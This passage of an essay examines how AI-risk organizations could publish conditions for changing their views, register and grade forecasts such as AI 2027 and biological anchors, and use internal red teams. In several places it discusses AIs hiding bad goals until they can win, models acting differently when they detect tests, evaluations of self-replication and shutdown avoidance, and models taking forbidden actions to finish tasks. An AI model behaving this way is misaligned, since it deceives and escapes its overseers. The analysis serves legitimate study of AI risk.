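The likelihood ratio shows when each side is right about the missing predictions. Suppose MIRI's thesis has two versions, one in which AIs with bad goals tend to reveal them early, and one in which they are patient and behave well until they can win. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a quiet year, with no serious sabotage by any deployed model, has an 80% chance if the thesis is false, a 40% chance if AIs reveal their goals early, and an 80% chance if they are patient. Someone who is 90% confident in the thesis, split equally between the versions, should fall to 87% after one quiet year. Five quiet years in a row, if they counted as independent, would lower that to 82%. It would stay near there because almost all the remaining confidence would be in the patient version, for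 which the likelihood ratio of a quiet year is exactly 1. If the first year had serious sabotage instead, confidence in the thesis should rise to about 95%.

Barnett and colleagues are right that a year without early signs of danger should lower the confidence of anyone who expected them. Yudkowsky is also right that AIs that were biding their time would show no early signs. But if a year with such signs would raise his confidence, a year without them has to lower it a little, and MIRI could publish by how much.

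A likelihood ratio of 1 restricts the optimists too. If well-behaved chatbots aren't evidence against patient AIs, they aren't evidence for safe AIs over patient ones either, so both sides keep their starting odds. Barnett and colleagues compare MIRI's suspicion of friendly AIs to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. The comparison works because everyone knows a great deal about coworkers, and almost none of them are poisoners. Without that knowledge, the cookies would prove little, and a large part of the disagreement is about how much comparable knowledge anyone has about AI.

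Barnett and colleagues say the edge cases MIRI cites as evidence look human, because Hitler was a real person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. A critic who signs as S.K. disagrees in a line-by-line annotation of their essay. S.K. points to GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which has no obvious human counterpart, and notes that Grok's outburst followed an xAI employee's instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so nobody had to trick it.

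Even if the drives are human, the AI could still be dangerous. Another commenter on the repost observed that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, simply for having preferences that other people don't share. The thesis requires only great power and differing preferences, so evidence about whether the drives are alien or human may hardly bear on it.

The complaint about reinterpretation is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI this capable friendly, and then described both as compatible with what they had always believed. Barnett and colleagues admit they can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting their old claims or whether those claims were always vague enough to fit anything. A dated statement with a threshold would have settled this, but without one, both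 sides argue by quoting old essays.

### Mechanize's own conditions

Barnett and colleagues name no condition that would change their own view, although they have as much at stake as MIRI does. Their essay opens, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. This suggests that catching some would matter, but they don't say how many it would take or whether a plot in a staged test would count. They read good behavior as a sign that AIs are safe and bad behavior as a sign that AIs resemble people, which is close to the fault they find in MIRI.

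Mechanize's argument about iteration suggests a better event to name. Mechanize thinks developers can make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them, and it cites the growing obedience of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Public evidence could contradict this. Mechanize could say, for instance, that it would revise its thesis if developers tried to remove some dangerous behavior and an independent evaluator found it more common in each of the next three versions. It could also promise to stop selling training environments for the skills involved until the trend reversed. Three such failures should make Mechanize doubt its thesis, though three successes might not change MIRI's mind, because MIRI expects such fixes to hold until the AI is too powerful to correct.

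A reviewer for Lawfare, a legal and security publication, names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Researchers can gather evidence now on how hard alignment is, and what happens before superhuman AI will become clear as events unfold. Whether a misaligned AI would succeed is a poor condition for an organization to set for changing its mind, because the only decisive test would be an actual attempt, which everyone wants to avoid.

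### Experts who broke their own commitments

Even a complete statement is useless if the organization ignores it. The closest evidence on whether people keep such commitments is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock's roughly two-decade study of experts on politics and economics.

For part of the project, Tetlock asked specialists on places such as the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, before an outcome was known, how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the most influential rival view was right. The last two answers give a likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule shows how much each expert had in effect agreed to change their confidence. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked them again how confident they were.

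Experts whose expectations came true came closer to changing their views as much as they had committed to. Among those whose expectations failed, the size of the shortfall depended on how they thought. Tetlock calls people who explain most things by one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many small ones foxes. Foxes whose expectations failed moved about 59% of the distance they had committed to, and hedgehogs about 19%. In some regions, hedgehogs even grew more confident after an outcome that should have made them less confident.

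For example, an expert might be 80% confident in her view and say that some outcome has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are. If it happens, her confidence should drop to 57%. A typical fox's would drop only to about 67%, and a typical hedgehog's to about 76%. An organization built on a single claim about AI risk will probably hire many hedgehogs.

The experts did not usually refuse to update outright. They gave reasons why the outcome didn't count:

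- the conditions for the forecast had never been met;
- an outside shock had intervened;
- the predicted outcome had almost happened;
- the forecast was right and only the timing was off;
- politics is too unpredictable for any forecast to be a fair test;
- it had been the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse;
- unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these excuses can be true in a given case. Their uneven use suggests bias, because experts who had been wrong relied on them much more than experts who had been right, and those who had been right seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. AI organizations can make the same excuses. A group that forecast disaster by a certain year can say it was wrong only about the timing, or that it was better to overestimate the danger. A company whose model misbehaves in a test can say that the test was artificial,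 so the conditions for its forecast had not been met.

A good statement sets a date and names a clear event, which rules out in advance the excuses about timing and near misses. But Tetlock's experts already had an event, a date and numbers of their own choosing, and they still changed their minds less than those numbers implied, because nobody was going to make them act on the result. Their answers were also confidential. A public promise might bind people more tightly, but in experiments by Dorison and colleagues, onlookers trusted those who persisted, which suggests that an organization might lose little trust by breaking its promise.

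People in these arguments keep proposing bets because the loser has to pay. But someone who bets on catastrophe cannot collect if it happens. Two commenters on the reposted essay by Barnett and colleagues therefore discussed paying the pessimist first. The sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately and, if the world was still normal at the end of 2034, get back $2,000 multiplied by the growth in global stocks. The sceptic guessed that there was a 25% chance the pessimist would fail to pay for reasons unrelated to AI. The exchange ended before they settled the terms, and $1,000 is a small penalty compared with an organization's funding.

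### How much the best cruxes could settle

Tetlock's more recent work with the Forecasting Research Institute tests whether people who disagree about AI risk can find evidence that would bring their views closer together. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and then in discussion with people from the other group. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

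The institute reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that, at the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Few participants on either side had changed their minds after four months of paid argument, possibly because AI was only one of many subjects and they had too little time for each other's best arguments.

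The institute therefore ran a smaller study in 2023 on AI alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant about 31. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

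Participants also looked for cruxes, or questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would move the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' estimates, the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

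Part of the reason is arithmetical. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence that is about 200 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. A crux also works only if the two groups disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that concerned participants think an event 60% likely and sceptics think it 20% likely. The concerned group's estimate of the danger would rise from 20% to 26% if the event happened and fall to 11% if it did not. Sceptics would expect that estimate to fall to 14% on average, because they doubt that the event will happen. If both groups thought the event 60% likely, neither would expect the other to move. An organization that wants an informative statement should therefore choose an event that its critics consider more or less likely than it does, which rules out much of what appears in such statements.

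The researchers concluded that the disagreement came mostly from different expectations about the long run and different general outlooks, and much less from a failure to listen. The groups were fairly close when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including large falls in population or very low well-being, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The 5% figure is rough because there were only 22 participants, many of them chosen because they disagreed. They also picked their cruxes in 2023, when models were much weaker. But if the figure is roughly right, an organization may be telling the truth when it says that nothing likely to happen in the next few years would overturn its thesis. It could still publish the smaller changes it would make, such as lowering its estimate from 20% to 15% after a given result, and Tetlock's findings suggest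 that it should write these down before it knows the result.

### Gaming and lateness

Once an organization publishes a condition for changing its mind, people who want it to change can target that condition. If MIRI announced that it would relax once models passed a particular audit, AI companies would have a reason to train models to pass it, which would make passing weaker evidence. S.K. also argues that the most advanced AIs can probably already tell when they are being tested, in which case good results show little about how they would behave elsewhere. Campaigners could likewise try to meet a company's condition by building increasingly contrived scenarios until a model misbehaved in one.

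The objection applies more to narrow conditions than to broad ones, since a trend across several companies' models over three years is hard to fake. An organization can also publish the general form of a test and let the adjudicator choose the details later, though this loses some precision and makes the choice of adjudicator matter more. If MIRI chose its audit well, a company that trains its models to pass it may have done some of the work MIRI wants.

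A more serious problem is that the evidence an organization names may come too late to act on. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a sceptical reader said they would change their mind if AI reached the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, on a real-world task that required long planning under uncertainty with unclear rewards. Another reader asked what situation everyone would be in by then. Strong AGI has the same problem as a test of *AI as Normal Technology*. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the central difficulty because they expect a sharp line between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that could, and developers can test ideas only on the safe side of it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which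 people can see problems and correct them.

If a company is right that useful evidence will arrive in time, it loses nothing by saying which evidence it is waiting for. But if it is wrong, waiting for proof will make it act too late, so its response should begin well before it is convinced. The usual rule of thumb is to act when the probability of a disaster exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the disaster. A company that thinks a catastrophe would be 50 times as costly as a pause should support the pause once the probability that it would avert a catastrophe passes 2%, even if the company still believes that catastrophe is very unlikely. It could publish that threshold and the observations that would raise its estimate to 2%.

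Organizations that fear AI face a milder version of the problem. If MIRI's condition is met too late, the world will have gone without the benefits of advanced AI for longer than necessary, but it can still build the technology. Barnett would say that this understates the loss, since many people alive now will die of illnesses that advanced AI might have cured in time. He also thinks a pause would do little to make AI safer. The possible loss of life is a reason for advocates of a moratorium to state conditions too, with dates early enough to help people alive now.

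## Forecasts registered in advance

Unlike a condition, which names one event that would change an organization's position, a forecast can cover dozens of ordinary things, such as test scores, revenue and spending on chips. These can be checked even if nothing dramatic happens. If an organization misunderstands AI, some of its forecasts should prove wrong long before anyone can settle how risky AI is.

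Registering a forecast gives it a fixed text, a date and a resolution rule. The fixed text stops forecasters from later misremembering their prediction as better than it was. The date establishes when to check the forecast, and the resolution rule establishes how to decide whether it came true, including which source to use and what to do if that source disappears.

### What registration did in psychology

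In a registered report, researchers send a journal their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before they know the results. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal decides at that point whether to publish. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

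Scheel and colleagues think the gap plausibly arises because journals can no longer favour positive results and researchers have less reason to keep analysing their data until they find one. Researchers might also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which may explain some of the gap.

Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan online but the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the results, has a weaker record. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. Both formats commit researchers to a plan, but a registered report also removes the reward for a particular outcome. An AI organization that posts forecasts on its own blog is closer to ordinary preregistration, because donors and readers will still prefer a forecaster who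 turns out to be right. A funder could imitate the registered report by promising next year's grant before the results are in, provided that the organization publishes the grades on its forecasts.

Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims, tried advance registration early. According to *Registered reports*, a paper in the journal PeerJ, the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a prototype of the format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, and a comparison over seventeen years gives circumstantial evidence that it reduced questionable research practices. But registration can improve a field's research practices without settling the question the field depends on, in this case whether the phenomena exist. In 2011 Daryl Bem still published nine experiments in a leading psychology journal that appeared to support their existence.

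### The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, registers and grades its forecasts more thoroughly than most organizations that consider AI very dangerous. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already published a year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the date on that post could have taken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not a neutral judge, since he helped write AI 2027. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He broke with the company in 2024 and then set up the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

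The scenario AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and gives numbers for much of what happens. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each one is unlikely.

The group then uses the story to correct its forecasts in four steps:

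1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Move your forecast earlier or later to match.

The estimate in step 3 is a pace relative to the scenario. If the scenario has a quantity doubling twice in a year and it actually doubles 1.3 times, the pace is 65%.

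AI Futures Project published its first grading in February 2026, covering predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and the group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. AI agents had appeared, impressed people and often bungled their tasks, much as the scenario described. The scenario was less accurate about competition. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

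The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the categories because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, so they did not want computing power to dominate the grade. This is a reasonable argument, and the choice made their scenario look worse, but they could have avoided having to choose by publishing an averaging rule with the scenario.

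Dividing the scenario's elapsed time by the pace gives the new date. The scenario begins in April 2025, and its takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, takes up all of 2027. The takeoff therefore starts 21 months in and ends 33 months in. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start about 32 months in and end about 51 months in. The table shows the results for the other averages.

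| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average moves the end of the takeoff by about a year. The group then adjusted further because it expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly. This gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

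The predictions about uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, scored badly because the scenario's starting value was too high. AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before METR released a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, uplift had risen only to about where the group had thought it was at the beginning of the year, so the grade did not reflect the progress made.

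The group graded itself again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, and put the pace at roughly 70–90%. It had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, left out one about Chinese computing power for lack of data, and split the uplift prediction in two. Each change has a plausible reason, but the August figure is not directly comparable with February's. The largest error was in a prediction about AI's prominence in the public mind, which the group measured by a survey. The survey showed no progress, but AI seemed much more prominent to the three forecasters than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but this resembles the excuses Tetlock collected from experts whose forecasts had failed.

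They also called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". In that section, the Chinese government consolidates its AI companies, which does not seem to have happened. The section also describes OpenBrain's security as good enough to stop organized criminals and disgruntled employees. The group doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI have security that good, because they are not secure against their own AI agents.

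### How the authors' dates moved

AI 2027 described the single year the group considered most likely, not its central forecast. The most likely year can be a good deal earlier than the median, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that something will have happened. The scenario's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when he began writing it, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had pushed back its doomsday, several exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

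The table gives each man's median for AGI, meaning here an AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The update focuses on an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to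 mid-2030.

Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given reliability. New models had kept up the faster trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need a horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the doubling time, which readers can check against METR's data, this change rests on his own judgment.

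In August 2026 the group's dates moved slightly earlier again, and by early October it had not published a newer forecast. The August update relies mainly on uplift and includes a simple model that anyone can rerun. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

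The result depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. METR's estimate could be as low as 1.04, which METR thinks is too low, and the same calculation then gives April 2030. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in a survey, which gives September 2027.

Forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently", but he chose the inputs for all three, so they are not fully independent. He says he did not work out the results in his head beforehand, and the group concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

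The grading accounts for little of this movement. Both men had moved their dates later during 2025, before the first grading. Lifland attributes his July 2025 move partly to corrections to the group's model, some of which came from an outside critic, and partly to METR's study of programmers. In April 2026 the grading appears as supporting evidence, after METR's data and the spread of coding agents. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the grading. A project that followed METR but had never written a scenario would probably have moved its dates in much the same way.

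Writing the scenario may still have had effects that don't appear in the dates, because people who have promised to grade their own forecasts have a reason to keep checking them. A missed forecast also changed Lifland's dates earlier in his career. In July 2022 he moved his median from about 2060 to about 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

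None of these updates gives the group's estimate of the danger. In 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that he thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He later pushed his median date for AGI back by about three years, then brought it forward by about a year and a half. If extra time makes catastrophe less likely, as people who campaign to slow AI down believe, his estimate of the danger should have fallen somewhat in 2025 and risen again in 2026. Publishing that estimate beside each new date would let readers see whether it changed in this way.

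In August the group also redefined its forecasts to assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Until then, some members had assumed something different from what the group's published notes implied. The new definition is more precise, but if governments do intervene, nobody will be able to count a forecast as wrong because AI advanced more slowly than predicted.

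### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It was one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s. Cotra compared the computation that the biggest AI project could afford with the computation needed to train such a system. The affordable amount grows as companies spend more and chips get cheaper, while the required amount falls as researchers find better algorithms. She guessed the required amount from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Her median estimate for when the two amounts would meet, making transformative AI affordable, was about 2050.

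Because Cotra published her inputs, others could grade them one at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast with data from the research group Epoch for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Over five years the two rates differ by a factor of about 230, and the error about algorithms alone accounts for a factor of about 65.

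The algorithm estimate rested mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match an image classifier from 2012 had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't yet work on it as directly as they can on a simple, well-defined test. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious gains. She had written that she spent less time on this component than on any other, which an outside critic seized on at the time. Her report gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the dates many forecasters now give as their central estimates.

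Cotra revised her forecast before anyone could grade it properly. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She also reported that this rise in probability implied a likelihood ratio of about 3 for everything she had learned since 2020.

Her most important reason was that she now set a lower bar. She thought an AI that automates most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly lead to everything else. She also noted that some benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters expected. Her list of corrections did not include the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the largest error, though she did expect research to speed up as investment grew. A reader commenting on the post asked whether she still thought algorithmic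 efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year.

Cotra acknowledged that she had "sluggish updating incentives", because a large revision makes people doubt the original work. She also said that most of her social circle believed in short timelines, a belief that made their careers look well chosen, and that she was less curious than she should be about people who thought her dates were too early. These pressures pull in opposite directions, and she did not know how to correct for them.

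In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a successor to Cotra's report, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Crox found that Davidson's model gives about 2030 when Epoch's figures replace the original inputs. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy opened a contest for arguments that might change its views on timing and risk, and it received 135 entries (Schukraft 2023).

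The revision seems to have had little effect on grants. Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should in theory move money from other risks, such as pandemics, toward AI. In practice the change made no difference, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find good grants for. Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, holds that the funder's long timelines had controlled its spending. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had described the method as a way to set bounds on timelines. If he is right, an error of twenty years matters less to the plan than it sounds, but an organization that uses a forecast only as a bound also has less reason to react when the forecast fails.

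### Grades for people who expected slow progress

The biological anchors forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress, though it came from a funder that took AI risk seriously. Forecasters who think the risk is small have also underestimated the pace. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had on average given about a 10% chance to what happened, and experts about 25%. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

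Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, did worse. Raising their estimate of extinction risk to match the AI experts' would take a likelihood ratio of about 8. On a typical question, the experts' forecasts beat the superforecasters' by a ratio of about 2.5. Even that ratio overstates the evidence about extinction, because the questions were about how fast AI improves, and someone can be wrong about that but right that people will keep control of AI. Still, anyone whose low estimate rested on powerful AI being far away now has less reason to hold it.

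Lifland once held a similar view. In 2021 he discounted early dates on principle because he thought people who choose to work on AI safety are disposed to believe in them. The suspicion is sensible, but using it as a rule was risky because it let him dismiss arguments without examining them. He didn't dismiss the missed forecasts about MATH and MMLU this way because he had made them himself.

Anthropic has made the boldest unresolved forecast of fast AI progress, predicting roughly AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it should have defined its terms better and made intermediate predictions. The post supplies a definition precise enough to test the forecast and puts its chance of coming true at about 6%. Redwood is a safety research group that takes the danger seriously,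 so it doesn't represent organizations that think the risk is low. Those organizations have published few forecasts that anyone could grade. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to spread over decades, but without a few dated intermediate figures, no one can tell whether it is spreading faster than that.

### The bet that Paul Ehrlich lost

The biologist Paul Ehrlich became famous in 1968 for *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass famine. That year he also helped found Zero Population Growth, a campaign group whose purpose depended on population growth being dangerous. The economist Julian Simon thought resources would become cheaper because people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of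 each. Simon would pay them the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and they would pay him if it had fallen.

The bet was close to ideal as a registered forecast. It had a date and a resolution rule, and it needed no adjudicator because the prices were public. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich's side sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

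Ehrlich did not change his mind. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off a skyscraper and says partway down that all is going well so far. Ehrlich's stubbornness was partly justified, even if the comparison sounds like an excuse about timing. Metal prices depend on recessions, new mines and the price of oil as well as on population. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), reran the bet over ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prices had a 40% chance of falling if Ehrlich was right about the danger and a 60% chance if Simon was right. Someone 90% sure of Ehrlich's thesis should then have dropped to 86% after prices fell.

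Ehrlich's mistake in 1980 was to accept a test whose result he would not treat as evidence. He and his colleagues chose the metals, and presumably thought then that prices would reflect scarcity. If he had written down how much a loss would change his view, he would have had to either change it by that much or admit that the bet was only about metals. In the 1990s he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he thought these trends measured the state of the environment and had little to do with human welfare. Each man wanted to bet on the numbers he expected to go his way, so the bets never tested their underlying disagreement.

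### Forecasts about alignment

The AI Futures Project's quantitative grades cover benchmarks, computing power, revenue and uplift, all of which produce numbers that outsiders can look up. The group put its claims about whether AIs are aligned in the qualitative category. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team wonders whether its model is actually honest or has only learned to be honest about things its testers can check. Nobody can settle this without tools for reading a model's internals, which are not yet good enough. The group gave no verdict on that passage, and even a favourable one would have shown little, because the uncertainty it describes would persist whether or not the models were safe.

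One prediction about AI behavior came closer to being gradeable. The scenario said that by late 2025 real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote limited the prediction to behavior that users had not encouraged. Grok's "MechaHitler" outburst was partly prompted and partly Grok's own. The group called it a potential counterexample and left the question open. The prediction was written down and dated, but its resolution rule did not cover mixed cases, and there was no adjudicator to decide them.

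A gradeable alignment forecast needs an event that different theories expect at different rates, and a way to count it. Some candidates already exist or could:

- The share of test runs in which a new frontier model takes a forbidden action to finish its task, on a private set of tests that an independent evaluator keeps unchanged for three years.
- Whether training a model to stop one kind of cheating also reduces other kinds that the training did not mention.
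- Whether a tool that reads a model's internals can say which of two models will misbehave, before anyone runs the tests.

Another candidate comes from Halstead, who suggests in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that alignment problems may become the main obstacle to automating coding. If engineers can't trust what an AI reports about its own work, they have to check the work, and uplift should grow more slowly than it does now even as benchmark scores continue to rise. If the gap between benchmark scores and uplift widened, and surveys found that engineers blamed the checking, that would suggest developers were losing ground on alignment. If the gap didn't widen, that would be weak evidence that they were keeping up.

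These forecasts are most useful when opponents register them on the same question. Suppose MIRI gives a 60% chance that the share of forbidden actions will be higher in 2028 than today, and Mechanize gives 15%. A reader who initially found the two equally credible should give MIRI's view 80% if the share rises and 32% if it doesn't. Each organization only has to say what it expects, even if it doesn't consider the test decisive.

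This would still leave out the patient AIs that MIRI fears most, because MIRI expects them to behave in tests as its critics expect safe ones to. That leaves tools for reading a model's internals. The relevant forecast for now is when these tools will be reliable enough for their results to count, and both sides could register a date today.

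## Internal red teams and recorded dissent

Registered forecasts expose errors only on questions somebody thought to ask. An internal red team can look for questions others have missed, including questions about the organization's thesis.

AI companies also use "red team" for teams that test models, for example by trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. Those tests can produce evidence about the thesis, but a tester who finds a flaw normally hands it to engineers to fix, and nobody has to reconsider why the company exists. A red team testing the thesis itself would build the best case at MIRI that people could control a superintelligence, and at Mechanize that they could not.

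Such a team needs four things:

- A mandate that names the thesis as a target. A team that may criticize only plans will leave the thesis alone.
- Access to the same data as the people it criticizes, and to their drafts before they decide.
- Protection for its members. Someone other than the people they criticize should set their pay and decide their promotions.
- A duty on leaders to answer in writing by a fixed date, saying which criticisms they accept and what they will change.

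Without the duty to answer, leaders can praise the team for its independence and carry on as before.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

An organization that hires people who share its thesis will have few doubters on its staff. The easy substitute is a devil's advocate, who argues the other side regardless of their own view.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree. In one experiment, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes in her own words, participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each then saw arguments that the experimenters had written but attributed to other participants. Two of these supposed participants agreed with the real one that the sum should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When he argued for a high sum, his arguments were always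 the same, but participants learned either that this was his real opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of further support for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter made them think more widely.

A follow-up by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and, if so, whether it matched the assigned position. A sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of these advocates, even one who believed what he was saying but was known to have been told to say it. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone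 who is pretending, and that a sincere dissenter frees other people to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

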